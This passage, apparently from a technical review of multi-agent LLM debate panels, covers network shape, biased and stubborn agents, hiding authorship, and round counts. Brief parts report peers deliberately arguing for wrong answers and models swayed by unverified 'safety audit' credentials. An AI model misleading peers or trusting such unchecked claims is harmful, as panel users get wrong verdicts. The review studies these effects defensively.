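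| 1 | 77% | 78% | 80% | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| No formula | 71% | 71% | 76% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

Raising the self-weight from 0 to 0.75 added 9 to 13 points, while the best and worst shapes at any one setting differed by 3 to 7 points. The ranking of the shapes varied by model. With GPT-3.5 and α = 0.75, the star scored 80%, the complete network 78% and the ring 75%. Han and colleagues say only that their standard errors were below 9 points, so gaps of 3 or 4 points could be noise. Without the weighting formula, a GPT-4o star did barely better than a single GPT-4o answer, so most of the star's gain came from the weighting.

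Han and colleagues' figures show the fastest agreement at α = 1, where agents give all the weight to themselves, although their discussion suggests that more self-weight slows agreement. The formula ignores the neighbours at that setting, but each agent has still read their reports before writing its verdict, so it can still conform to what it read. At α = 0, neighbours that copy one another at the same moment can swap verdicts and still disagree.

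Panels agreed sooner in the complete network than in the ring at every setting, and were usually a little more accurate. But Han and colleagues found that adding links and reducing the weight each agent gave its own opinion led GPT-4o panels to reach more wrong verdicts with high confidence.

Centralized panels were less accurate with a weaker model in the hub. With GPT-4o in the hub and one branch, and GPT-3.5 in the other branch, the hub answered correctly 82% of the time. Swapping the two models lowered this to 77%, even though the panel still contained several GPT-4o agents. A similar swap between large and small Llama models lowered accuracy from 80% to 76%.

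The hub also agreed more with the branch that ran the same model as the hub, 87% against 74% in the first of those panels. Han and colleagues call this a same-model bias. But two copies of a model tend to give the same answer even without seeing each other's output, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the hub gave more weight to reports from its own model.

### Whether the shape changes the outcome

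*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, October 2026) and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, October 2026) have contradictory titles, but they are about different things.

| | Dhayalkar | Passaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | State how probable a claim is | Choose the same one of two words as a partner |
| Right answer | Yes, for 30 of 45 claims | None |
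| Models | Eight, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 |
| Agents | 12 real agents; 10,000 simulated | 1,000 to 100,000 simulated |
| Outcome | Average belief after a fixed number of exchanges | Time to agreement, which word wins, and how easily a minority overturns it |

Dhayalkar placed 12 real agents in complete, ring and star networks, and in a "small-world" network, which adds a few long-range links to a mostly local one. After eight exchanges, average belief in false claims differed by at most 0.11 between networks for the same model, but by up to 0.82 between models. In simulations of 10,000 agents, based on each model's measured responses, network connectivity explained none of the variation in final belief. With four of the eight models, the population came to believe false claims in every kind of network, because small increases in belief accumulated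 over many exchanges. Rewording the messages had a larger effect than changing the network, moving the simulated average by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model.

Passaro and colleagues used a coordination task called the naming game. Two agents each choose a word, such as "she" or "he", and score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five attempts. The researchers simulated the agents using earlier measurements of how each model responds to every possible memory.

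Sparse networks slowed agreement for three of the four models. With QwQ-32B, agents with four neighbours took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as agents that could meet anyone, and agents with 16 neighbours took at most 1.8 times as long. Llama didn't follow the pattern, and on three word pairs the order was reversed.

The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most often in every network. The two exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "she" won at least 95% of the time when any two agents could meet, while "he" won between 71% and 100% of the time when each agent had four fixed neighbours. In a further case, Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when everyone could meet but always did with four fixed neighbours. The agreement disappeared when the researchers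 kept reshuffling the neighbours, so it depended on repeated contact between the same agents.

The two studies therefore mostly agree that the model, more than the network, determines where the group ends up. They differ on how much the exceptions matter, and Passaro and colleagues also measured speed, which an average final belief can't show. Dhayalkar overstates his own results when he says that the choice between networks "hardly matters". Mistral-7B's panels of 12 finished with an average belief of 0.47 in false claims, close enough to the middle that a shift of 0.11 could change the panel's answer.

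His design also removed one of the main ways a network could matter, because each agent read only one neighbour per exchange, even in the complete network. On most deliberating panels, an agent in a complete network reads all the others at once and sees how large the majority is.

The number of peers an agent sees can change its response. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told agents running Mistral 7B how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, and asked whether they would share it too. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, an agent did so at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the same proportion, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were wrong about how posts would spread, most of all in networks where some agents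 had many more contacts than others.

Sharing a post is a different task from answering a question, and these agents had far more contacts than agents on any ordinary panel. But the result makes it risky to assume that findings about agents reading one peer at a time will hold for agents reading seven. For panels of a dozen agents or fewer that must find a right answer, the direct evidence is still the modest and uncertain differences that Han and colleagues measured.

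### When one agent is biased

The network's shape matters more when an agent is unreliable. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) studied panels of five copies of a model that predicted a person's income bracket, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a hospital would readmit a patient. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with answers based only on the person's gender, then counted how many later decisions differed from those in a matching run without the replacement.

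The contrast is clearest for Qwen3-8B. When the hub of a star gave the biased answer, the other four agents changed about 27% of their decisions, and the hub later changed 22% of its own. Biased answers from one, two or three of the outer agents had almost no effect on the hub's final decision, but it changed in about 13.5% of cases when all four were biased. In a complete network, later decisions also changed little with up to three biased agents, and about 12% changed with four.

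Chains were more vulnerable. A biased first agent changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions, and a biased second agent changed 32% of the third's. Bias near the end of the chain usually did more harm because fewer agents remained to correct it. With Gemma-4-26B, a biased first agent changed 17% of later decisions, while a biased fourth agent changed 30%.

Other features of the design also favoured the complete network. Agents in that network all wrote independent first answers and settled the result by vote. In the chain, every agent after the first read a peer's answer before writing its own, and the last agent decided alone. In the star, the outer agents read the hub's answer before writing their own, so only the hub's first answer was independent. Some of the apparent effect of shape may therefore come from the order of answering or the final vote.

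When Qwen3-8B changed a decision, it tended to follow the bias, whereas Gemma-4-26B in chains tended to move against it. Gemma-4-12B changed up to 20% of its final decisions in a chain without favouring either direction, so an audit that looked only for differences between men and women could have missed the disruption. The agents' explanations may not reveal the problem either. Qwen3-8B sometimes rejected gender as a reason but still reversed its decision, saying that evidence it had previously found sufficient was too weak.

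### When one agent never changes its mind

Abedini and colleagues used the Friedkin–Johnsen model to calculate how far a completely stubborn agent can pull a panel. Let ψ be the share of an ordinary agent's settled belief that comes from its peers, with the rest coming from its own first belief. In a star with a stubborn hub, each of the other N − 1 agents takes a share ψ of its belief from the hub. Adding the hub itself, and averaging over the panel, gives the hub's share of the final average opinion:

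hub's share = (1 + (N − 1)ψ) / N

In a complete network, the other agents also read one another, which dilutes the stubborn agent's influence. If each gives it a weight w among its peers, its share is

share in a complete network = 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / (N(1 − ψ(1 − w)))

With eight agents, ψ = 0.5 and equal weight for every peer (w = 1/7), a stubborn agent at the hub of a star determines 56% of the final opinion. A stubborn outer agent in a star determines 17%, and a stubborn agent in a complete network determines 23%. An equal share would be 12.5%. Enlarging the panel to sixteen reduces a stubborn agent's influence much more in a complete network, where its share falls to 12%, than at the hub of a star, where its share is still 53%.

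When ψ = 1, the ordinary agents have no attachment to their first beliefs, and the stubborn agent's share is 100% whatever the network's shape. The shape then affects only how quickly the stubborn agent takes over. These predictions come from an averaging model, so they are least reliable for language models that drift on their own.

Dhayalkar ran simulations in which up to 10% of the agents kept a fixed belief of 0.95 in a claim, whether it was true, false or unsettled. These agents moved the population's average belief by at most 0.15, but they often prevented agreement. With Qwen2.5-3B, the share of populations that agreed fell from 91% to 17%.

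Passaro and colleagues found that a fixed minority could overturn an established word, and that the size it needed depended heavily on its members' positions in the network. In a network where a few agents had many links, the median minority needed was 3% of the population if its members were the best-connected agents, 16% if they were scattered at random and 35% if they were the least connected. This task has no true answer, which may make the other agents easier to sway.

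### Limiting the damage

The safest response to these findings is to avoid routing everything through one agent. If the task requires a hub, it should run the most reliable model available, and the designer should test that model on questions with known answers. Dhayalkar's pairwise test takes little extra effort and can be done before any panel runs. It presents a model with a false claim and a peer's opinion, then measures which way the model's belief shifts.

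Chataigner and colleagues recommend having agents decide independently before they communicate, and adding more agents after a vulnerable position. In their tests, a chain was less sensitive to a biased answer when the first agent received the last agent's answer and made the final decision, or when Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering. Such tests also need repeated runs without a biased agent, because some models change many decisions between runs anyway.

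Prompts can also make agents more resistant to their peers, by telling them to examine a peer's claim step by step or to rely on a verified source. Abedini and colleagues warn that agents that resist a bad peer also resist a good one and may never agree. They prefer to adjust trust in each agent by periodically including questions with known answers and reducing the weight of agents that get them wrong. They report that this limited a stubborn agent's influence while the panel continued to cooperate well. This method requires a supply of questions with known answers that resemble the real ones, and an agent that is reliable on those questions could still be wrong on others.

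## Hiding who wrote each answer

Most prompts label which answer is the agent's own. These labels can cause identity bias, in which the agent gives an answer more or less weight because of who is said to have written it. Anonymization, the obvious countermeasure, removes every label that identifies an answer as the agent's own or a peer's.

### Removing the labels

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, a follow-up to their *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared two versions of the same prompt. The standard version gives the question, then the agent's latest answer, labeled as its own, then the peer's answer, labeled as another agent's opinion. The anonymous version puts both answers under one heading and numbers them 1 and 2 in random order. Both versions end by asking the agent to consider the opinions and answer again. In the fence example, the anonymous prompt would show B one answer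 ending in 10 and another ending in 11, without indicating which one B had written.

The order has to be random, because if an agent's own answer always came first, the number 1 would identify it as well as a name would. The program also has to send each prompt as a fresh conversation, because an agent whose chat history still contains its first answer can recognize that answer by matching the text.

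In one example, a Llama 3.1-8B agent had to explain a baby's persistent diarrhoea after a gut infection. It first chose the correct answer, a temporary lack of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer chose fructose intolerance, even though the peer's reasoning blamed the milk. When the answers showed who wrote them, the agent reached the correct answer again, then cited the other agent's opinion and switched to its peer's answer. Without those labels, it compared the two explanations and kept the correct answer.

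### Separating belief from identity

Choi and colleagues measure the effect with two rates, counting only cases in which an agent and its single peer disagreed. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the agent switches to the peer's previous answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it keeps its own. The two rates can add up to less than 1 because the agent may switch to a third answer.

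More conformity than obstinacy isn't enough to prove identity bias, since the agent may have doubted its own answer all along. To separate the two causes, the researchers extend the counting model from *Debate or Vote*. Let a_own and a_peer be the agent's counts for its own answer and its peer's, and let S be the sum of its counts for all answers. In the earlier model, reading an answer added 1 to its count. Here it adds w_own for the agent's own answer and w_peer for the peer's, which gives

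conformity = (a_peer + w_peer) / (S + w_own + w_peer)

obstinacy = (a_own + w_own) / (S + w_own + w_peer)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

gap = [(a_peer − a_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / (S + w_own + w_peer)

The first difference in the brackets is the belief term, and the second is the identity term. If the labels have no influence, the two weights are equal and the identity term is zero.

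Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for its own answer and 2 for its peer's. If both weights are 1, conformity is 3/7 and obstinacy is 4/7, so the agent usually keeps the answer it believed more strongly. If the peer's weight is 3, conformity rises to 5/9 and obstinacy falls to 4/9, so the agent defers more often than not, even though it believes its own answer more strongly. The belief term contributes −1/9 to the gap (conformity minus obstinacy), and the identity term contributes +2/9.

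Nobody can observe the weights directly, so Choi and colleagues subtract the gap without labels from the gap with labels and call the result the Identity Bias Coefficient. It is positive when labels push agents towards their peers. The coefficient equals the identity term only if the two weights have the same total in both versions. In the example their total rises from 2 to 4, so the coefficient is 1/9 + 1/7 = 0.25, while the identity term is 0.22.

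On a panel of identical agents, the gap without labels should average zero. Suppose agent A answers 11, agent B answers 10, and each reads the other's response. Without labels, both receive the same two texts. If readers of those texts choose 11 70% of the time, A keeps its answer 70% of the time and B switches 70% of the time, so the gap is −0.4 for A and +0.4 for B. The two gaps cancel whichever argument is better, and whether or not the counting model is right.

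### How much the labels mattered

The experiments used panels of five agents, each reading one peer's answer. Five small or medium-sized open models answered questions from GPQA, GSM8K, a medical licensing-style exam and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Labels pushed agents towards their peers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and both exceptions involved Mistral 7B. Across all 20, the gap averaged 0.19 with labels and −0.02 without.

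The results for the medical questions were:

| Model | Conformity, labels shown | Conformity, labels hidden | Gap, labels shown | Gap, labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.800 | 0.512 | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.709 | 0.498 | 0.435 | 0.027 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.618 | 0.509 | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.543 | 0.392 | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.404 | 0.408 | −0.082 | −0.067 |

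The paper's results table doesn't give the number of disagreements, but Qwen-32B's rates exactly fit a total of 125. If that is the total, the agents adopted the peer's answer 100 times with labels and 64 times without. That sample is small but more than enough to establish such a large difference.

Without labels, Llama's gap changed sign, so its agents favoured their own answers. Mistral's gap on GSM8K shrank only to −0.157, from −0.302 with labels. Differences in belief should cancel out among identical agents, so the remaining gaps must come from chance or from something else that set an agent's own answer apart. Choi and colleagues do not explain them.

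Giving the agents different personas, such as a doctor and a programmer, reduced the effect of labels on Qwen-32B from 0.58 to 0.39. The effect was larger in round 3 than in round 2 for the models tested. The paper is inconsistent about larger groups. According to its main text, identity bias can compound as the number of peers grows, but in its appendix, the effect on Qwen-7B was smaller with four disagreeing peers than with one.

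Anonymization also leaves the size of the majority visible. If the agent with counts of 3 and 2 reads four peers who all give the other answer, and every text, including its own, has a weight of 1, its conformity is (2 + 4) / (5 + 5) = 60%. It abandons its stronger belief because it is outnumbered, even without any identity bias.

### Fewer bad switches, similar accuracy

Hiding the labels reduced harmful switches more than helpful ones. On the medical questions, Qwen-32B agents with the right answer switched to a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often. When agents with the wrong answer read the right one, they corrected theirs 14.9% less often.

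These percentages are relative to different starting rates, so they can't be compared directly. The underlying rates can be roughly estimated by assuming that every disagreement was between a right and a wrong answer. Overall conformity was 80% with labels and 51% without, so removing the labels would have cut harmful switches from about 68% of cases to 24%, and helpful ones from 92% to 78%. An agent that had disagreed with its peer would end up right about 62% of the time with labels and 77% without.

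Hiding who wrote each answer nevertheless left final accuracy largely unchanged on the four question sets for the three models that Choi and colleagues compared. One likely reason is that agents rarely disagreed. Five agents answering 272 medical questions had 1,360 chances to disagree. If they did so only 125 times, a 15-point gain in accuracy on those answers would raise the agents' average accuracy by about 1.4 points. Even that gain may not show up in a vote, because changing one agent's answer often doesn't change the winner.

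Choi and colleagues also prove that, in their model, anonymization cannot raise average accuracy. The martingale result from *Debate or Vote* still holds when agents weight their own and their peers' answers differently, provided that all agents start with the same beliefs. An agent that overweights its peer follows the peer more often both when the peer is right and when the peer is wrong, and these effects cancel. The reconstruction above suggests that Qwen-32B did slightly better than the theorem allows, presumably because it could judge some of the arguments once the labels were gone.

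Hiding labels can also lead an agent to the wrong answer on particular questions. The researchers examined five cases in which a Llama agent kept a right answer with labels and lost it without them. In four, the agent gave all the opinions equal weight and settled on a wrong one. The researchers picked these cases because anonymization had failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

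### Labels that name a group

A prompt can identify an author without saying "you" or "your peer", for instance by calling one agent a human and another a Qwen model. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested such labels on 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered every question alone, and only questions it got right counted. It then saw the same question in a new conversation, after seven scripted peers had all named the same wrong option without giving reasons. The conformity rate is the share of right answers that the model changed to the peers' option, whereas BenchForm counts a change to any other answer.

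Without group labels, the average conformity rate was 13.3%. The researchers then divided the participants into AI assistants and humans, into the tested model's own family and GPT models, or into meaningless "Blue" and "Green" groups. The table averages the results across these three groupings. In the last two columns, one of the seven peers is an ally who gives the right answer.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
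|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Models followed their own group slightly more than unlabelled peers and the other group much less. The meaningless labels reduced the other group's influence most, cutting conformity to 4.2%. Human majorities were the exception, with a conformity rate of 11.8%, not significantly different from the unlabelled rate, possibly because models already assume that unlabelled study participants are human.

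In Asch's experiments on people, a single ally sharply reduced conformity. Here, an ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference, and an ally from the other group made models conform more. When a lone human gave the right answer against six AI assistants, models followed the AI majority 20.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% when no one dissented. In a mixed panel, labelling the only agent with the right answer as an outsider could therefore make the others less likely to adopt its answer.

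Every majority in this experiment was wrong, so low conformity to other groups looks like protection. A model that discounts Green agents' answers regardless of their content would also discount their corrections. The experiment could have measured this effect only if some majorities had been right.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering halved the conformity rate without labels to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects. Conformity was then 8.1% to the model's own group and 5.6% to the other, and neither differed significantly from 6.7%. Group labels may therefore matter less than the table suggests on a panel whose agents write out their reasoning. The study tested only a single reply to scripted peers, so we don't know whether the effects grow or fade over several rounds.

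Labels presenting peers as reliable had stronger effects. Soffer and colleagues described some peers as having passed a safety audit or been trained to follow safety guidelines. When the prompt did not mention whether the tested model had such a credential, conformity to the wrong majority was 19.6% if the majority had one and 6.2% if it did not. Conformity reached 35.8% when the model and the majority both had the credential and the one correct peer did not. The credential was a single unverified sentence and was irrelevant to questions about science or logic.

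### When it helps to know the author

The case against hiding authorship is that some agents are more reliable than others. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time on two-option questions and its peer, independently, is right 90% of the time. They disagree on 42% of questions, and the peer is right in six out of seven of those disagreements. If the agent knows this and always follows the peer, it is right 90% of the time. If it knows nothing about the authors and can't judge the arguments, it has to guess whenever the answers differ, and it is right only 75% of the time.

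Choi and colleagues tested for this drawback in an appendix, giving Qwen-7B agents different personas on the medical questions and measuring conformity to a "doctor" and a general "assistant". Hiding the labels lowered conformity to the doctor from 52% to 35% and to the assistant from 64% to 43%, a drop of about a third in both cases. Even with the labels visible, the agents had not favoured the doctor.

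This test can't settle the question, because the doctor persona had no more expertise than the assistant persona. Both ran on the same model and scored about 80% alone. The samples may also have been tiny, since the printed rates are consistent with as few as 23 disagreements with the doctor and 14 with the assistant. Choi and colleagues say future work should test larger and more realistic differences in expertise. They also say they want to be able to control the influence of identity information, not remove it in every case.

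Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, studied agents whose peers differed greatly in reliability. In their method, the agent first reads how each named peer answered five earlier questions and writes a profile of the peers' reliability. It then receives the new question, the peers' answers and the profile, but no longer sees the earlier questions. The agent therefore has to judge the peers' records before their new answers can distract it.

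They compared this with an agent that saw only the current answers. In one setting, the four peers were Gemini 3 Flash and three much weaker models. In the other, one peer always had the right answer and the other three argued for answers based on deliberate errors. The table averages results across the eight models they tested, with the peers' reasoning shown.

| Questions and peers | No history | Profile from history |
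|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, one strong and three weak peers | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| GPQA, one strong and three weak peers | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, three deceptive peers | 81.7% | 91.4% |
| GPQA, three deceptive peers | 74.7% | 81.3% |

The profiles helped most when the other peers were trying to mislead the agent. With ordinary peers, the average gain was 2.5 points on one test and zero on the other. Each model answered only 90 MMLU-Pro questions and 40 GPQA questions, so a single GPQA answer is worth 2.5 points. The deceptive setting also favours the method, because it includes a peer that is always right, and that peer's record perfectly predicts whether its next answer will be right.

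Agents can ignore their peers' records even when given them. In an earlier experiment, Zhou and colleagues put the history and the current answers in the same prompt and trained small models to answer correctly. They then reversed the peers' roles, so that the peer with the perfect record gave the wrong answer and the unreliable one gave the right answer. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it had mostly judged the current texts and ignored the records. The two-step method made agents use the records, but this also made them vulnerable when a trusted peer was wrong. The same reversal lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by more than 40%.

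### Recognising an author by style

Removing names from answers doesn't remove the writing habits that can identify the model. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, asked models which of four model families had written an analysis of a political statement, with all identity labels removed from the prompts. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about 70% of the time without examples and 99.6% with 40 labelled examples, while Llama 3.3-70B did no better than chance without examples. A small classifier trained for the task scored 0.978 out of 1 on texts about new statements.

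Some of the clues were obvious. GPT-5.2 repeatedly called claims "not verifiable as stated", and Gemini sometimes mentioned that Google had trained it. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that models can also find clues to human authors in short, anonymized scientific texts.

Dietrich's results show that some models can recognise authors when asked to choose from a list, but not that agents do so unprompted during a deliberation or that recognising authors changes their answers. However, he cites his earlier measurements, in which anonymization reduced identity bias in a similar system but didn't eliminate it. Those measurements also suggest that hiding identity in only one part of a system can be misleading, because biases in different parts may have been cancelling each other out.

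Writing style can reveal who wrote an answer mainly on mixed panels. If all agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, an agent can't use style to tell its own answer from its peers'. On a mixed panel, it may recognise its own model's writing or another model's. In LLM Council, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, four models from different companies answer separately, and each then evaluates the others' answers with the names removed, according to VentureBeat. Dietrich's results suggest that removing the names may not be enough to hide authorship in a program like this.

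A designer can have one model paraphrase every answer before anyone reads it, which should remove much of the style. But this adds a model call for each answer and, as Dietrich warns, may change the meaning. In the fence example, carelessly paraphrasing "ten gaps plus one" as "ten posts" would make a correct argument wrong. Removing phrases that name a model and requiring a common format take less computation and are less risky, but leave more of the style intact. Showing only final answers would hide almost all of the style, but also the reasoning that lets agents find mistakes.

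### A track record without a name

An agent can use a peer's track record without knowing the peer's name. The program can label each answer, including the agent's own, with how often its writer was right on earlier questions of the same kind. For example, the agent might see that an answer's writer was right on 45 of 50 such questions, but not whether the writer was the agent itself, a rival model or a supposed doctor.

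The record should be specific to the task, because an agent that is good at mathematics may be poor at looking up facts. *Σ-Mem* (2026) proposes a memory that keeps such a record for each peer and type of task and updates it as outcomes become known. The program should calculate the record itself and never take it from an agent's text, since the models in Soffer and colleagues' study accepted unchecked credentials.

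Short records are unreliable. An agent that is right 60% of the time has a 34% chance of getting at least four of its first five questions right. Very precise records can undo the anonymity, because an agent that sees "45 of 50" in every round can use the number to identify the author. Reporting broad bands, such as "above 80%", would make this harder. The agent might still defer to a strong record when the argument is wrong, as Gemini 3 Flash did. None of these studies compared anonymous records with named ones.

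Hiding the author labels is a sensible default when the agents are copies of one model. It takes almost no effort, and a persona adds no expertise that the other agents need to know about. If the panel's members differ greatly in measured accuracy, the designer should use questions with known answers to test anonymous answers with and without their authors' accuracy records. The test should count separately how often agents correct a wrong answer and how often they abandon a right one.

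## Setting the number of rounds

In the fence example, two rounds were enough for B to correct its answer. A third round would help an agent that reads only B, because that agent would see the right answer, 11, for the first time. But it would also give A and C another chance to abandon 11. Whether another round is worthwhile depends on how often agents switch from wrong answers to right ones, how often they do the reverse, and how many are already right.

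### The accuracy threshold

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expresses this with two rates. Let a be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in one exchange, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If a share p of the agents is right beforehand, the exchange corrects a(1 − p) and spoils bp, so

change in p = a(1 − p) − bp = a − (a + b)p

Average accuracy stays the same when p = a / (a + b), rises when p is below this threshold, and falls when p is above it.

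Suppose agents correct a wrong answer with probability a = 0.3 and abandon a right one with probability b = 0.1, which puts the threshold at 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. A panel that starts at 0.60 accuracy gains 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and loses 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so it rises to 0.66. A panel that starts at 0.85 gains 0.045 and loses 0.085, so it falls to 0.81. The second panel gets worse even though its agents are three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, because it starts with nearly six right answers for every wrong one. Another round can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones, even with the same agents and prompts.

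Each exchange closes a fraction a + b (here 40%) of the remaining distance to the threshold. The weaker panel rises from 0.60 to 0.66, then 0.696, then 0.718, so its gains shrink from 6 points to 3.6 and then 2.2. Most of the benefit comes early, even though the agents behave the same way in every round.

An outside check on the agents' changes can raise the threshold. If a program accepts 90% of the changes from wrong to right answers and only 20% of the changes from right to wrong, the rates become 0.27 and 0.02. The threshold then rises to 0.93, and the panel at 0.85 improves to 0.87. A fair comparison has to apply the same check to the vote without discussion.

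### When the rates depend on the peers

The formula assumes that a and b stay the same however many peers are right. Conformity violates this assumption, because an agent with the right answer is more likely to abandon it when four peers disagree than when one does. An agent with a wrong answer also rarely changes it when all its peers agree with it, as in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's split-evidence test.

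He compares constant rates with two alternatives, in which x is the share of an agent's peers who are right:

| Peer influence | Chance that a wrong agent becomes right | Chance that a right agent becomes wrong | Effect on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | a | b | Moves towards a / (a + b) |
| Proportional to peers | ax | b(1 − x) | Rises if a is larger than b, falls if it is smaller |
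| Stronger for large majorities | ax² | b(1 − x)² | Moves away from b / (a + b) |

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the balance point in the last row is 0.25. A panel at 0.85 then rises to 0.88, whereas constant rates would lower it to 0.81. A designer who assumes the wrong kind of influence could stop a debate while it is still improving.

When a majority's influence grows with its size, accuracy can also rise on some questions and fall on others while the overall average stays the same. Suppose a and b are both 0.4, and 60% of the agents are right on each question in one half of the set and 40% on each question in the other half. After one exchange, these figures are about 62% and 38%. The average is still 50%, but over further rounds the agents move towards unanimous right answers on the easier questions and unanimous wrong answers on the harder ones.

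Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends counting answer switches in two ways to find out which kind of influence a panel has. The first groups switches by how many peers are right, and the second by how many peers share the agent's own answer. The second count helps distinguish agents that recognise good answers from agents that follow the majority.

A designer also learns little by estimating a and b from a debate and then checking whether that debate started below its threshold, because the estimated threshold always lies above the starting accuracy when accuracy rose and below it when accuracy fell. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers start out right, 120 wrong answers become right and 60 right ones become wrong. The estimates are a = 120/400 = 0.3 and b = 60/600 = 0.1, so the threshold is 0.75, which is above the starting accuracy of 0.6. But it was already clear from the counts that 60 more answers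 were right after the exchange. The estimated threshold is informative only when used to predict what will happen on other questions or in a later round.

Agents would switch some answers even without peers. Suppose they answer afresh each round, with a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Their average accuracy stays at 60%, but from one round to the next, 37.5% of wrong answers become right and 25% of right answers become wrong. Estimates of a and b therefore need a reflection control too.

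### Costs that average accuracy misses

One exchange weakens a vote by making the agents less independent, and further rounds add to the loss. In a second model by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, each agent sometimes copies a randomly chosen peer. If five agents do this half the time, the effective number of independent voters falls from 5 to 3.0 after one exchange, 2.2 after two and 1.6 after four. On a two-answer question that each agent gets right 60% of the time, the majority vote is right 68% of the time before any exchange, and its accuracy falls towards 60% as the rounds continue. The real three-agent panels studied by Batra and colleagues lost as much independence over twelve rounds.

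More rounds also have to compete with the separate samples that the same tokens could buy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the accuracy that agents must reach for the debate to win. Let p₁ be an agent's accuracy in round 1, p its accuracy at the end, k the number of samples that cost as much as the debate, and n the panel's effective number of voters at the end. Using a normal approximation to the vote, the debate wins if

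z(p) > z(p₁) × √(k / n), where z(p) = (p − ½) / √(p(1 − p))

Suppose five agents each answer a two-option question correctly 60% of the time, their final answers have a correlation of 0.5, and their messages are as long as in his MMLU-Pro experiment. A debate with one exchange uses as much compute as 13.7 samples, so each agent would have to be right 75% of the time afterwards to match a vote over that many samples. That rises to 80% after two exchanges and 83% after three. On a question that each agent usually gets wrong, extra samples make a wrong vote more likely, so discussion needs much lower accuracy to match the vote.

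### Results on different tasks

The largest reported gain from a first exchange comes from a system with an outside check. In *From Soliloquy to Agora*, Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026) had two teams of agents turn written descriptions of planning problems into equations and code. One team used GPT-4o and the other used DeepSeek-V3. A solver, a program that finds the best solution to such equations, ran each team's code. If either team's code failed or the two results differed, each team read both solutions, revised its own and ran it again, up to three times.

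On ComplexLP, a set of complicated linear problems, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 79.3% with the first exchange. The paper also reports these scores for runs without any debate, with 54.1% for GPT-4o alone and 79.3% for the GPT-4o team when it could consult stored solutions to earlier problems. Most or all of the gain may therefore come from the team's workflow and memory. The complete system scored 81.1%, which is two more problems solved than the team without debate if the set has 111 problems, as the percentages suggest.

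Results on a harder problem set are stronger evidence for exchange. Both teams' initial answers were wrong on 34% of the problems, and debate produced a correct solution to about a quarter of these, which no vote between the two original answers could have done. The solver probably helped by exposing broken code and differing results. It couldn't check whether the equations described the problem correctly, so two teams that made the same modelling mistake would have had no difference in results to discuss.

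The value of later exchanges varied by problem set. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy on IndustryOR, a set of realistic industrial problems, rose from 71% to 74% as the limit increased from one exchange to three. On the easier NL4Opt set, the third exchange lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 92.5%. These results match the prediction that a panel with few errors left has more correct answers to lose, but each change is only two or three problems.

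Small models answering exam and maths questions gained little from extra rounds. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared debate methods on 13 datasets and found that accuracy levelled off or fluctuated as rounds increased. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell slightly after the first few rounds, with all agents running on Llama 3.1-8B. Choi and colleagues had seen similarly flat accuracy across rounds when they tested debate against voting.

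Adding agents seemed to work better than adding rounds:

| Agents on the panel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3.1-8B | 53.4% | 55.8% | 53.4% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.6% | 67.8% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Li, Duan and colleagues attribute the increase to a higher chance that one agent finds the right reasoning, but their other results suggest that voting could explain it. Five separate samples followed by a vote scored 56.8% on MATH and 67.0% on MathVista, almost the same as the five-agent debates. Each score comes from 500 questions and has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the table is weak evidence for any particular panel size.

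Agents answered questions about social customs more accurately after a single exchange. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,600 stories set in 75 countries. Two small models judged whether a character had followed local etiquette, commented on each other's judgment and decided again. A larger model settled any remaining disagreement. In 20 of 21 pairings, the final decisions were more accurate than those of either small model alone.

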